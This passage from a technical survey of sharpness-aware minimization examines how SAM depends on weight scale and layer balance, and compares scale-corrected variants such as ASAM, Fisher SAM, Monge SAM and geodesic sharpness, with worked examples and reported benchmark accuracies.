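This split favours layers with small weights, because a function-preserving rescaling that shrinks a layer's weights enlarges its gradient. The layer with smaller weights therefore gets a longer perturbation, and the difference is even larger relative to the weights. Multiplying one layer's weights by α and dividing the next layer's by α changes the ratio of their relative perturbations by a factor of α⁴, which is 16 if one layer's weights double and the other's halve. In Kwon and colleagues' example, the perturbation is 6% of w1 and 97% of w2 at the first starting point, but 1.8% of w1 and 151% of w2 at the second.

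Huang and colleagues aim to reduce noise, not dependence on scale. The gradient norm from a single batch is unreliable, so the shares fluctuate. Their method replaces that norm with a running average of its square and keeps the total radius the same. By the calculation above, this strengthens the dependence on scale, because the ratio between the relative perturbations now changes by a factor of α⁶.

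### SAM's pull towards balanced layers

From (0.2, 0.05), SAM reaches the curve of minima and then moves along it towards (0.2, 0.2), because sharpness is lowest there. To first order, a step of length ρ from the curve raises the loss by at most ρ√(w1² + w2²), which is smallest where w1 = w2. For ρ = 0.05, the largest rise is about 0.040 at (0.8, 0.05) and about 0.015 at (0.2, 0.2). Kwon and colleagues write that sharpness is "maximized" where the weights are equal, but the calculation shows that it is minimized there, and SAM would be attracted only to a minimum.

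The same drift occurs for any loss ℓ that depends on two weights only through their product p = w1w2. The gradient is ℓ′(p)(w2, w1). Let n = √(w1² + w2²), and suppose ℓ′(p) is positive. SAM computes its gradient at the point (w1 + ρw2/n, w2 + ρw1/n), where the product has a new value p̃. With infinitely small updates, the imbalance D = w1² − w2² then changes at the rate

dD/dt = −(2ρℓ′(p̃)/n) · D

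Here t is the number of steps times the learning rate. If ℓ′(p) is negative, the formula holds with the absolute value of ℓ′(p̃). At ρ = 0 the right-hand side is zero, so the imbalance stays constant, which is the conservation law for gradient flow. For any positive ρ the imbalance decays.

The imbalance D keeps decaying after the network fits the data. With the squared error ½(w1w2 − 1)², the slope at the shifted point of a minimum is about ρn, so D decays at a rate of about 2ρ². At ρ = 0.05 and a learning rate of 0.1, D halves roughly every 1,400 steps. Doubling ρ makes the decay four times as fast. ASAM keeps D constant in this example because its shifted point is a multiple of (w1, w2), so the gradient there is still a multiple of (w2, w1). Consistent with this, Kwon and colleagues found that ASAM settles on the part of the curve nearest its start.

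Li, Zhang and He (2024), in *Implicit Regularization of Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Scale-Invariant Problems*, proved more general versions for two weight vectors x and y. If the loss depends on the single number xᵀy, SAM drives the difference between ‖x‖² and ‖y‖² towards zero, provided ρ is small and the data are noisy enough. If the loss depends on the whole matrix xyᵀ, the difference shrinks until it reaches a threshold that depends on the run.

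The decay rate contains the slope of the loss, so the weights balance faster on examples that the model fits badly. Li, Zhang and He observed this when they added noise to the data. This may help explain why SAM tends to beat SGD by more on noisy data. A common variant of SAM splits each batch into parts and perturbs the weights separately for each part. This strengthens the pull toward balance, because slopes of opposite sign no longer cancel before SAM computes the perturbation. Sharing one radius among many layers weakens the pull, by a factor of up to √D for D pairs of factors.

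The experiments used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a way to fine-tune language models with less compute and memory. LoRA freezes each large weight matrix and trains a correction to it, the product XYᵀ of two narrow matrices. X starts random and Y starts at zero, so training begins far from balance. During fine-tuning of RoBERTa-large, a language model with 355 million weights, SAM reduced the imbalance between X and Y in early, middle and late layers.

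They then tested whether balancing helps without SAM. Their method, balancedness-aware regularization (BAR), multiplies one factor by slightly more than 1 and the other by slightly less before each ordinary update, which barely changes the product. On six tasks with few training examples, the language model OPT-1.3B averaged 77.6 with plain LoRA, 78.4 with SAM, and 78.5 and 79.2 with two versions of BAR. The averages for RoBERTa-large, in the same order, were 80.0, 81.3, 80.9 and 81.2. Scores on single tasks varied between runs by up to nearly five points, so it is uncertain whether SAM or BAR is better. But balancing alone improved the averages about as much as SAM did, and on one task it took 3% more time than plain LoRA, while SAM took three and a half times as long.

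Balancing lowers λmax without changing the function, so it could account for some of the drop in λmax that Foret and colleagues measured in a wide residual network trained with SAM. As far as the published results show, nobody has yet separated this effect from the effect of changes in the function in that network.

### Why the pull does not fade, and how robust SAM is to ρ

The pull persists because SAM's perturbation has length ρ even where the gradient g is tiny. *The Crucial Role of Normalization in Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Dai, Ahn and Sra, 2023) compares SAM with a simplified version that theorists often analyze, which perturbs the weights by ρg instead of ρg/‖g‖. The "normalization" in the title refers to this division by the gradient norm, not to normalization layers.

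"The Crucial Role of Normalization in Sharpness-Aware Minimization" analyzes losses of the form ℓ(xy) with the minimum at xy = 0. Every point on either axis is then a minimum, and the curvature at (0, y) is proportional to y². When the learning rate η is large, gradient descent stops on the y axis near y² = 2/η. SAM without gradient normalization stops near the point where (1 + ρy²)y² = 2/η. Standard SAM continues to the neighbourhood of the origin, the flattest minimum. For η = 0.4 and ρ = 0.1, y² is 5 for gradient descent, about 3.7 for SAM without normalization and about 0 for standard SAM.

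Dai and colleagues found the same contrast in a ResNet-18 that they started from weights with 100% training accuracy but only 48% test accuracy on CIFAR-10. Gradient descent left the test accuracy at 48%, while SAM steadily raised it and kept the training accuracy at 100%. The simplified version of SAM stayed where it started when ρ was small and left the region of perfect training accuracy when ρ was larger.

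Dai and colleagues conclude that SAM is robust to the choice of ρ, which seems to contradict the example in which SAM stops. Their explanation assumes that the perturbation is negligible next to the weights, which is false at (0.3, 0.033), where w2 is smaller than ρ. They proved only for smooth, bowl-shaped losses that SAM does not diverge at any ρ if gradient descent converges at the same learning rate. Even then, the weights are only guaranteed to get within some distance of the minimum, and the bound on the remaining loss grows with ρ².

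### Deeper networks and weights smaller than the radius

Moon, Si and Yun (2026), in *Minor First, Major Last*, studied how SAM's behaviour changes with depth. Their L-layer networks multiply each input coordinate by the product of L weights, one from each layer. All layers start with the same weights, so the effects they found do not come from balancing.

With one layer, SAM converges to the same classifier direction as gradient descent. With two or more, the result also depends on the size of the starting weights relative to ρ. This is clearest in a variant of SAM that moves every weight by exactly ρ in the direction that raises the loss. For two layers and a single training example, a weight w on a coordinate with input value μ changes at a rate proportional to μ(w − ρ), so it grows if it starts above ρ and shrinks to zero if it starts below, even when its coordinate is the most informative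 one. With an odd number of layers greater than one, a weight that starts below ρ converges to ρ instead, and its coordinate never gains much influence.

Ordinary SAM, with a perturbation of total length ρ, treats the coordinates unequally in a different way. With two layers, the product of weights for coordinate j grows at the relative rate

2μ_j(1 − ρμ_j/n)

where n is proportional to the weights and acts as a measure of their overall size. When n is small, the bracket is smallest for the largest inputs. Take inputs of 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8, ρ = 1, and starting weights of 0.4. Then n is about 7.8. The weakest coordinate grows at a rate of 3.9, while the strongest one shrinks at a rate of 0.4. As the weights grow, the lead passes from the weakest coordinate through the middle ones to the strongest. Gradient descent favours the strongest from the beginning.

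If the starting weights in this example are below about 0.2, they all collapse to zero and the network never fits its one training example. If they are above about 0.77, the strongest coordinate has the highest growth rate throughout. Both thresholds are proportional to ρ, so halving the starting weights has the same effect as doubling the radius. Moon and colleagues proved that when the loss goes to zero, two-layer SAM approaches the same direction as gradient descent, provided that its direction settles. In that case the two methods differ only at finite times, but the difference can still matter because real training stops after a finite time.

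The theory covers linear networks, mostly trained on a single example. To check it on real data, Moon and colleagues trained convolutional networks on MNIST and plotted which pixels most influenced the output. Faint background pixels had more influence under SAM than under gradient descent. This agrees with the theory, but the comparison is only qualitative.

### Weight norm in scale-invariant layers

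In a layer followed by normalization, no other layer needs to compensate when the weights grow. For such weights w and any positive c,

L(cw) = L(w)

Differentiating L(cw) = L(w) with respect to w gives c∇L(cw) = ∇L(w), so multiplying the weights by c divides the gradient by c. Differentiating again gives c²H(cw) = H(w), so the same scaling divides the Hessian by c². Differentiating L(cw) = L(w) with respect to c at c = 1 gives wᵀ∇L(w) = 0, so the gradient is perpendicular to the weights.

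SAM's perturbation is therefore also perpendicular to the weights. Its length is ρ for every scale factor c, because SAM divides by the gradient norm. For a single scale-invariant weight vector, the perturbation turns the vector by an angle of arctan(ρ/‖w‖). With ρ = 0.05, a vector of norm 1 turns by about 2.9 degrees and a vector of norm 10 by about 0.29 degrees. Only the direction of w affects the output, so SAM at norm 10 with radius 0.05 tests the same change in the function as SAM at norm 1 with radius 0.005. At a minimum of the loss, the largest rise in loss within radius ρ is about ½ρ²λmax, which is 100 times smaller at norm 10 than at norm 1.

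The simplified version of SAM that Dai and colleagues analyzed would be even more sensitive to the weight norm. Its perturbation ρg shrinks as the norm grows, so the relative perturbation falls with the square of the norm. The same relationship holds between layers in ordinary SAM, which divides one radius among them in proportion to their gradients. Suppose two scale-invariant layers have norms of 1 and 10 and would have equal gradients if both had norm 1. With ρ = 0.05, the perturbation turns the first layer's weights by 2.85 degrees and the second's by only 0.03.

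Real networks combine scale-invariant layers with others. Li, Zhou and Xu (2026) proved in *Weight-norm Criticality* that the 1/c² law still gives a lower bound for these networks. When the scale-invariant weights are multiplied by c, λmax of the full network is at least 1/c² times the largest eigenvalue of the original Hessian block for those weights. In a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100, they shrank only the scale-invariant weights and λmax rose rapidly, in line with the bound.

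### How weight decay and the learning rate move the norm

The norm of a scale-invariant layer changes throughout training. Since the gradient is perpendicular to the weights, each SGD step with learning rate η lengthens them, adding η²‖g‖² to ‖w‖². Weight decay with coefficient λ shortens them, removing about 2ηλ‖w‖². Let G be the average squared gradient norm that the layer would have at ‖w‖ = 1. At the actual norm it is G/‖w‖², so the two effects cancel when

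‖w‖⁴ = ηG/(2λ)

Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Spherical Motion Dynamics*, proved that the norm converges to this equilibrium if G changes slowly. Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2023), in *Rotational Equilibrium*, derived the corresponding norms for optimizers that adjust each weight's step separately, such as Adam and Lion. AdamW is a version of Adam that keeps weight decay out of the gradient. The last column of the table follows from their formulas for a constant ρ and G, once the norm has settled.

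| Optimizer | Equilibrium norm is proportional to | Relative perturbation after a tenfold cut in η |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, with or without momentum | (η/λ)^(1/4) | 1.8 times as large |
| Adam with weight decay inside the gradient | (η/λ)^(1/3) | 2.2 times as large |
| AdamW and Lion | (η/λ)^(1/2) | 3.2 times as large |

Raising the weight decay tenfold has the same effect as cutting the learning rate tenfold. So a value of ρ tuned under one schedule or weight decay gives a different relative perturbation under another, even in the same architecture.

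Whether the norm has time to settle also depends on the learning rate. Kwon and colleagues trained on CIFAR with an initial learning rate of 0.1, weight decay of 0.0005 and momentum of 0.9. With these settings, the bound that Wan and colleagues proved on the squared distance from equilibrium shrinks by a factor of e about every 500 steps, a little more than one pass over the data. At a learning rate of 0.001, the same reduction takes 50,000 steps, or about 128 passes. Towards the end of a schedule that lowers the learning rate to zero, the norm can no longer follow its equilibrium, and the relative perturbation stays close to its value when the learning rate became small.

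Ordinary updates have a correction for weight norm that SAM's perturbation lacks. According to Kosson and colleagues, one step of SGD with momentum m at equilibrium turns a scale-invariant weight vector by an angle of about √(2ηλ/(1 + m)). This is 0.42 degrees at the settings above. The angle does not depend on the weight norm or the size of the gradient, so layers with very different norms learn at similar speeds. The angle of SAM's perturbation does depend on the weight norm, so it can differ widely between those layers.

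SAM also changes the norm itself. It computes the gradient g′ at the shifted point w + ε, and g′ is perpendicular to w + ε, not to w. Hence g′ᵀw = −g′ᵀε, and an update of −ηg′ changes ‖w‖² by

2ηg′ᵀε + η²‖g′‖²

The first term is positive as long as g′ has a positive component along ε, so SAM lengthens the weights faster than SGD does. If η = 0.1, λ = 0.0005, G = 1, there is no momentum, and g′ equals the original gradient, the equilibrium norm is 3.2 for SGD, 4.9 for SAM with ρ = 0.05 and 6.0 for SAM with ρ = 0.1. Doubling the radius raises the relative perturbation by only about 65%, because the weights grow too. This rough calculation suggests that weight growth offsets part of any increase in ρ in scale-invariant layers.

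Late in training, when the network fits the data and gradients are small, weight decay dominates. Lyu, Li and Arora (2022), in *Understanding the Generalization Benefit of Normalization Layers*, analyzed this phase for full-batch gradient descent in networks where all weights together are scale-invariant. The norm falls and the Hessian grows as 1/‖w‖², until λmax reaches 2/η, the edge of stability. Let S be the largest Hessian eigenvalue after rescaling the weights to norm 1, which Lyu and colleagues call the spherical sharpness. The norm then settles near

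‖w‖² = ηS/2

At a learning rate of 0.1, a network with S = 20 has a weight norm of about 1, and one with S = 2,000 has a norm of about 10. A fixed ρ would therefore be a larger fraction of the weight norm for the flatter function, the one with S = 20.

Lyu and colleagues proved that gradient descent then slowly reduces S, a scale-corrected sharpness. In a VGG-type network on CIFAR-10, training accuracy reached 100% after about 680 steps. Over roughly the next 47,000 steps, S fell and test accuracy rose from 69.1% to 72.0%. Training then became unstable, and test accuracy climbed to 84.3%. The effect disappeared when they removed either normalization or weight decay. S therefore falls somewhat without SAM in normalized networks trained with weight decay.

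Li, Zhou and Xu derived the same boundary for individual layers and linked it to sudden spikes in the training loss. In small normalized networks, the spikes coincided with periods when a layer's norm stayed below a closely related threshold, which uses the curvature along the gradient instead of λmax. In ResNet-50, layers crossed their thresholds to different degrees. Li, Zhou and Xu also trained a Transformer with 187 million weights on 100 billion tokens, using AdamW with weight decay of 0, 0.5 and 1. Stronger decay brought more frequent spikes, but this supports the mechanism only loosely, because values of 0.5 and 1 are far above common practice and Transformers are not strictly scale-invariant.

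At the edge of stability, the network's raw sharpness no longer depends on the function it computes. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian is 2/η, so the worst rise in loss within radius ρ is about ½ρ² · 2/η = ρ²/η. With ρ = 0.05 and η = 0.1, this is 0.025 whether the network has S = 20 or S = 2,000.

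## Sharpness measures and optimizers that cancel weight scale

SAM searches for high loss within a fixed distance of the weights. The corrected versions do the same search over a different region. If a rescaling doubles one weight and halves another without changing the network's function, the corrected region becomes twice as wide along the first weight and half as wide along the second, so it still contains the same functions.

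### Adaptive sharpness

Kwon and colleagues, who showed how SAM can stop at a start with one small weight, define the region through an invertible matrix T_w that depends on the weights w. Adaptive sharpness is

max L(w + ε) − L(w), over all ε with ‖T_w⁻¹ε‖ ≤ ρ

They require that, for every scaling matrix A that leaves the loss function unchanged,

T_Aw⁻¹ A = T_w⁻¹

Under this condition, rescaling the weights and the perturbation together does not change the perturbation's normalized length. Substituting ε = Aε′ then proves invariance in three lines:

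max L(Aw + ε) over ‖T_Aw⁻¹ε‖ ≤ ρ

= max L(A(w + ε′)) over ‖T_Aw⁻¹Aε′‖ ≤ ρ

= max L(w + ε′) over ‖T_w⁻¹ε′‖ ≤ ρ

The last line uses the condition for the region and L(Av) = L(v) for the loss.

The elementwise form takes T_w = diag(|w1|, …, |wk|), so the region is an ellipsoid that extends ρ|w_i| along weight i. In the two-weight example, with loss ½(w1w2 − 1)², a perturbation changes the weights by fractions a and b with a² + b² ≤ ρ². At every minimum, this changes the product of the weights from 1 to (1 + a)(1 + b). With ρ = 0.05, the largest rise in loss is 0.0026 at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1). With the ordinary ball, it was 0.0026 at (1, 1) and 0.125 at (10, 0.1).

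Elementwise normalization cancels positive scale factors even when every weight has a different one. It therefore also handles activations such as the squared ReLU, where doubling a neuron's incoming weights requires dividing its outgoing weights by four to keep the network's output unchanged. Dong and Cheng include this case in their general rescaling. They also list the reordering of hidden neurons as a symmetry, which needs no correction because it only changes the order of the weights.

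The filterwise form sets the width for every weight in a convolution filter to the norm of that filter. For a weight outside any filter, the width is that weight's own absolute value.

Kwon and colleagues rule out normalizing by the norm of a whole weight matrix because each neuron can have its own rescaling factor. For example, if two neurons have incoming weights of norm 3 and 4, the matrix has a Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of squared entries) of 5. Doubling the first neuron's weights raises the matrix norm to 7.2. The condition requires the normalizer to double for the first neuron and stay the same for the second, which a single number cannot do.

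The same objection applies to filterwise normalization, although Kwon and colleagues list it as satisfying the condition. A neuron's incoming weights form one filter, so their rescaling factor cancels. Its outgoing weights, however, are spread across the next layer, with one slice in each filter. If a filter has weights 3 and 4 and a rescaling divides only the first by 3, the filter's norm falls from 5 to 4.1, but invariance requires a normalizer of 1.7 for the first weight and 5 for the second. Filterwise normalization is exactly invariant only if all neurons in a layer are rescaled by the same factor.

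Biases, the constants that a layer adds to its outputs, have a further symmetry. Adding 5 to every output bias of a classifier leaves its probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on differences between the scores, but it would change a width proportional to the size of the bias. Kwon and colleagues therefore give biases a constant width. However, multiplying a hidden neuron's weights and bias by the same factor then no longer cancels exactly, because the bias keeps its old width. Normalizing the biases did not improve test accuracy in their experiments.

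For numerical stability, ASAM replaces T_w with T_w + ηI, where η = 0.01 is a constant unrelated to the learning rate. This makes the region 0.1% wider along a weight of 10, 10% wider along a weight of 0.1, and eleven times as wide along a weight of 0.001. At ρ = 0.05, the adaptive sharpness of the two-weight example is 0.0026 at (1, 1), 0.0029 at (10, 0.1) and 0.15 at (1000, 0.001). Invariance is therefore only approximate, and it fails for weights that are small compared with η. Such weights are not rare. A common initialization gives the weights of a 3×3 convolution with 512 input channels a standard deviation of about 0.02, and η widens the region by half for a weight of that size.

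### The ASAM update

ASAM uses the same linear approximation as SAM. Writing ε = T_w ε̃ turns the ellipsoid into an ordinary ball of radius ρ, in which the slope of the loss is T_w g. The worst step in the ball is ε̃ = ρT_w g/‖T_w g‖, and converting back gives

ε = ρ T_w² g / ‖T_w g‖

In the elementwise form, the perturbation ε moves weight i by ρw_i²g_i/√(Σ w_j²g_j²). Like SAM, ASAM then computes a second gradient at w + ε and applies it at w. It adds only a few elementwise multiplications to SAM's two gradient computations.

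A rescaling that multiplies w_i by some factor divides g_i by the same factor, so the product w_i g_i and the relative perturbation ε_i/w_i do not change. In a scale-invariant layer, ASAM therefore rotates the weights by an angle that does not depend on their norm. The learning rate and weight decay can still change the norm, but this no longer changes the effective radius, except through η and the biases.

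Training with ASAM still depends on weight scale because ASAM subtracts the gradient from the perturbed weights without rescaling it. For example, the points (0.9, 1) and (9, 0.1) both have a product of 0.9. ASAM perturbs their weights by the same percentages, but the descent step at a given learning rate changes the product about 45 times as much at the second point. Plain gradient descent has the same dependence.

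Kwon and colleagues also prove a generalization bound. It has the same form as SAM's, except that it uses the highest loss over the ellipsoid, and the term that grows with the weights depends on ‖w‖²/(η²ρ²). The proof needs the stabilizing constant η to guarantee that the ellipsoid contains a ball of radius ηρ, to which SAM's argument applies. At η = 0.01 and ρ = 0.5, that ball has a radius of 0.005, a tenth of SAM's default radius. The bound is not invariant to rescaling the weights, because rescaling changes ‖w‖².

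The elementwise form resembles the box that Keskar and colleagues searched earlier, which was wider along larger weights. The box limits each coordinate of the perturbation separately instead of its total length, and the box's fixed minimum width has the same effect as a large η. Kwon and colleagues also tried a box in training, and it gave lower test accuracy than the ellipsoid.

### Measures that did not begin as optimizers

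Several groups proposed scale-corrected measures to assess trained networks. Kwon and colleagues describe the normalized flat minima of Tsuzuku and colleagues (2020) as a normalization by node, the level at which weights can be rescaled without changing the network's function. The measure requires the weights to be at a critical point, where the gradient is zero, so it is unsuited to guiding the search for one. Kwon and colleagues rejected the alternative of factoring each weight matrix into scaling factors and a scale-free remainder because it would slow the optimizer.

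Petzka and colleagues (2021) introduced relative flatness, which starts from a decomposition of the generalization gap. One term measures how representative the training data are, and the other how robust the loss is to changes in the network's features. For one layer, the measure adds up, over all pairs of neurons s and s′,

⟨w_s, w_s′⟩ · Tr(H_ss′)

Here w_s is the vector of weights coming into neuron s, and H_ss′ is the Hessian block of mixed second derivatives for neurons s and s′. Multiplying w_s by α multiplies the first factor by α and divides the second by α, with α² in place of α when s = s′, so each term keeps its value. A later training method, FAM, minimizes relative flatness.

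*A Scale Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Network Minima* (Rangamani, Nguyen and colleagues, 2019) treats weight settings as the same point if they differ only by layerwise factors whose product is 1. It measures the length of a perturbation by dividing each layer's squared perturbation by that layer's squared weight norm. Sharpness is then the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian under this metric, estimated with a version of the power method, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the Hessian. In the two-weight example, this sharpness equals 2 at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1). Because the metric uses one norm per layer, it does not cancel separate factors applied to each neuron.

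Using this measure, Rangamani and colleagues still found that large-batch solutions were sharper than small-batch ones, so differences in balance between layers cannot fully explain the extra sharpness in their networks.

### Metrics that follow the predictions

The ellipsoids above are cases of a region εᵀGε ≤ ρ², where G is a metric. Within such a region the worst step, to first order, is

ε = ρG⁻¹g / √(gᵀG⁻¹g)

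SAM uses the identity matrix for G, and ASAM uses T_w⁻².

Kristiadi and colleagues assume that G changes along with the coordinates, so their argument does not cover a rescaling, which moves the network from w to Aw in fixed coordinates. A rescaling preserves the eigenvalues of G⁻¹H only if the rule that computes G from the weights satisfies G(Aw) = A⁻ᵀG(w)A⁻¹. Kwon and colleagues' condition guarantees this for G = T_w⁻².

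The Fisher information matrix F satisfies the requirement, and its definition does not use weight sizes. F is the average of vvᵀ, where v is the gradient of log p(y|x, w), over inputs x and over labels y drawn from the network's own predictions. For a small step ε in the weights, ½εᵀFε approximates the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions before and after the step. If w and Aw give identical predictions for every w, log p is the same at both, and the requirement follows from the chain rule. The same argument applies to any smooth symmetry, including the matrix symmetry of attention.

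Kim and colleagues used F as the metric in Fisher SAM (2022), which perturbs the weights by ρF⁻¹g/√(gᵀF⁻¹g). *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD Toward Flat Minima* (Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta, 2026) measures sharpness by tr(F⁻¹H) and proves that this quantity is invariant at a minimum.

The proof of invariance assumes that F is positive definite near every minimum, which is false for networks with a continuous rescaling symmetry. Like the gradient of the loss, the gradient of log p for each example is perpendicular to the symmetry directions, so F maps these directions to zero and has no inverse. *Directions That Don't Drift* checks the perpendicularity numerically in a small attention model. The share of the loss gradient along joint rotations of the two weight matrices was 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁶, compared with 0.35 for a random pair of tensors. *Gauge Fiber Bundle Geometry of Transformers*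 also describes the Fisher metric as degenerate along the symmetry directions of attention, and uses the Euclidean metric to resolve the degeneracy.

The two-weight example can be worked out in full. Half the squared error is, up to a constant, the negative log-likelihood of a normal distribution with variance 1 around the output, which gives

F = [w2², w1w2; w1w2, w1²]

with the semicolon separating the rows. Multiplying F by the rescaling direction (w1, −w2) gives zero, so F⁻¹ does not exist. At a minimum the Hessian is also zero in that direction, so one can drop it and take the trace over the remaining direction. The result is 1 at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1).

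The measure is still invariant but no longer informative, because F and H are the same matrix at a minimum of this loss. The same is true of any network that fits its training data exactly under squared error, where tr(F⁻¹H) only counts the directions that change the predictions on the training inputs. Ahmed and colleagues train classifiers with the logarithmic loss, where F and H can differ.

The number of entries in F is the square of the number of weights, or 625 trillion for a network with 25 million weights, so practical versions keep only the diagonal. Ahmed and colleagues sum H_ii/(F_ii + λ), where the small constant λ prevents division by numbers near zero, and they acknowledge that this diagonal estimate is only approximately invariant. Under rescaling, λ breaks the invariance, since each ratio would stay the same without it. With λ = 0.01, the two-weight example gives 1.98 at (1,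 1) and 1.50 at (10, 0.1), so the less balanced network now looks flatter. For symmetries that mix weights, dropping the off-diagonal entries also breaks the invariance.

According to *Monge SAM* (Jacobsen and Arvanitidis, 2025), Fisher SAM estimates each diagonal entry f_i of the Fisher information matrix from squared gradients on the batch, then uses 1/(1 + cf_i) in place of 1/f_i, where c is a tuning constant. The 1 in the denominator does not change when the weights do. When gradients are small, it dominates, so Fisher SAM takes almost the same step as SAM.

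### Monge SAM

Monge SAM, by Jacobsen and Arvanitidis, treats the loss as a surface above weight space and measures distance along that surface. It needs neither the probabilistic model nor the diagonal approximation. The metric is G = I + ggᵀ, where g is the loss gradient. Its inverse has a closed form, and the perturbation is SAM's divided by √(1 + ‖g‖²), so Monge SAM takes about as much compute as SAM.

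The Monge SAM paper calls its method reparametrization-invariant, but the method does not cancel a rescaling. The identity matrix in G is the same at every point, and it would have to change with the weights to cancel one. The points (0.9, 1) and (9, 0.1) have the same product of weights, but with ρ = 0.05, SAM's perturbation lowers that product by 0.066 at the first and 0.45 at the second. Monge SAM's perturbation lowers it by 0.065 and 0.33. The correction is small and disappears near a minimum, where the gradient g goes to zero and the perturbation becomes the same as SAM's.

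SAM can settle at saddle points and even at maxima if ρ is large compared with the curvature, and Monge SAM's shorter step also reduces this risk. Jacobsen and Arvanitidis ran both methods from 200 random starts on a surface with a maximum in the centre and a circular valley around it. At ρ = 1, the maximum attracted SAM more strongly than it attracted Monge SAM.

### The matrix symmetry of attention

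Attention has a matrix symmetry between its query and key weights. If G and H now denote these two weight matrices, with one column per dimension of the head, then (GA⁻¹, HAᵀ) gives the same product GHᵀ as (G, H) for any invertible matrix A. Da Silva, Dangel and Oore (2025) point out in *Hide & Seek* that the value weights, which determine what information a patch passes on, have the same symmetry with the output weights that follow them. Together, these symmetries make half of the weights redundant in a layer with one head, but only about 4% in a layer with 12 heads, because A can mix only dimensions within a head.

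Elementwise normalization cancels A if A is diagonal, but not if A mixes columns. It also makes sharpness depend on rotations, which leave ordinary sharpness unchanged. Suppose the query and key weights are both the row (1, 0), so their product is 1, and the loss is half the squared error. Rotating both rows by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) twice and keeps the product at 1, but elementwise adaptive sharpness at ρ = 0.05 falls from 0.0026 to 0.0013. The rotation spreads the product over four nonzero weights instead of two, so the same total relative change in the weights has less effect. In a head with 64 dimensions, the equivalent rotation can change adaptive sharpness by a factor of about 64.

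Geodesic sharpness, the measure that da Silva and colleagues propose, replaces the size of each weight with a matrix. For a perturbation (ξ_G, ξ_H) of the two weight matrices, one of their two metrics gives the squared length

Tr[(GᵀG)⁻¹ξ_Gᵀξ_G + (HᵀH)⁻¹ξ_Hᵀξ_H]

If A transforms the weights and the perturbation together, its factors cancel inside the trace. The second metric, called mixed, weights ξ_Gᵀξ_G by HᵀH and ξ_Hᵀξ_H by GᵀG, and is also invariant.

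The search also excludes perturbations that only move towards equivalent weights, and it follows geodesics, the counterparts of straight lines under the metric. In the two-weight example, the allowed perturbations change both weights by the same percentage, and the path from (w1, w2) is (w1eᵇᵗ, w2eᵇᵗ), where b sets the direction and size of the change and t runs from 0 to 1. At ρ = 0.05, the sharpness is 0.0027 at every minimum.

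No closed formula is known for these paths in attention, so da Silva and colleagues add a second-order correction to the straight line. For suitable choices of metric, dropping the correction recovers existing adaptive measures. They apply the new metric only to attention weights and keep elementwise normalization for the fully connected, convolutional and LayerNorm weights.

The first metric requires solving a matrix equation at each step of the search, and the computation this takes grows with the cube of the head dimension, which was 64 in their experiments. The mixed metric needs only matrix products. With either metric, they expect the network's ordinary forward and backward passes to take most of the time.

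The construction assumes that G and H have full column rank, so that GᵀG and HᵀH are invertible. Da Silva and colleagues add a small multiple of the identity to these products in case they are not invertible. Like η in ASAM, this breaks exact invariance, but they found that it did not affect their results as long as the constant was small enough. *A Link between Shock-wave Theory and Symmetry-reduced Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) states a similar restriction for transformers. Its reduction applies only in regions where no transformation except the identity leaves the weights unchanged.

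Da Silva and colleagues found that geodesic sharpness correlates more strongly with the generalization gap than adaptive sharpness does, but the sign of the correlation changes between tasks. They say this limits the measure's use in optimization, and do not propose a training method.

| Measure or method | What sets the width of the region | Symmetries it cancels | What remains | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
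| Elementwise adaptive sharpness, ASAM | Size of each weight | Any positive factor per weight | Mixing matrices in attention, biases, effect of η | ASAM costs about the same as SAM |
| Filterwise adaptive sharpness | Norm of each filter | One factor per layer | Separate factors per neuron | About the same as elementwise |
| Rangamani and colleagues' measure | Norm of each layer | One factor per layer | Separate factors per neuron | Repeated products with the Hessian |
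| Fisher SAM, full matrix | Change in the predictions | All smooth function-preserving symmetries | F has no inverse along them | Far too high for large networks |
| Fisher SAM, as implemented | Squared gradients plus a constant | None exactly | Close to SAM when gradients are small | Slightly more than SAM |
| Monge SAM | Slope of the loss | None exactly | Same as SAM near a minimum | About the same as SAM |
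| Geodesic sharpness | GᵀG and HᵀH in attention, weight sizes elsewhere | Mixing matrices in attention, factors per weight elsewhere | Biases, symmetries too costly to remove | Slightly more than adaptive sharpness |

### How much ASAM improves accuracy

In 2021, Kwon and colleagues compared SGD, SAM and ASAM on eight image classifiers for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and on ResNet-50 for ImageNet. SGD ran for twice as many passes over the data because SAM and ASAM compute two gradients per step. The table shows some of the test accuracies in percent.

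| Network and dataset | SGD | SAM | ASAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide residual network (WRN-28-10), CIFAR-10 | 96.34 | 96.98 | 97.28 |
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-100 | 73.12 | 75.16 | 75.86 |
| Wide residual network (WRN-28-10), CIFAR-100 | 81.56 | 83.42 | 83.68 |
| PyramidNet-272, CIFAR-100 | 88.91 | 89.36 | 89.90 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 75.79 | 76.39 | 76.63 |

ASAM had the highest average accuracy in every CIFAR comparison, but in most of them its margin over SAM was smaller than SAM's margin over SGD. On CIFAR-100, SAM gained an average of 1.5 points over SGD and ASAM gained another 0.5, excluding a VGG network that failed to train in some runs. On ImageNet, ASAM gained 0.24 points over SAM, and the standard deviation over ASAM's three runs was 0.18 points.

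The tuning favoured ASAM. Kwon and colleagues searched a wide range of radii for ASAM and chose 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 1.0 for CIFAR-100, but for SAM they took 0.05 and 0.1 from Foret and colleagues. They also used 0.05 for SAM on the PyramidNet, although Foret and colleagues' search had given 0.2 for a PyramidNet on CIFAR-100. Part of the 0.54-point difference in that row may therefore come from a poorly chosen SAM radius.

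In a German-to-English translation task, with SAM and ASAM both tuned on validation data, a Transformer trained with Adam scored 34.86 on the test set in BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations. Adding SAM gave 34.78, and adding ASAM gave 35.02. With wrong labels on 60% of the CIFAR-10 training images, a ResNet-32 reached 82.5% accuracy with SGD, 86.6% with SAM and 87.4% with ASAM. At 80% wrong labels, ASAM fell to 67.7%, below SAM's 69.9% and SGD's 68.4%.

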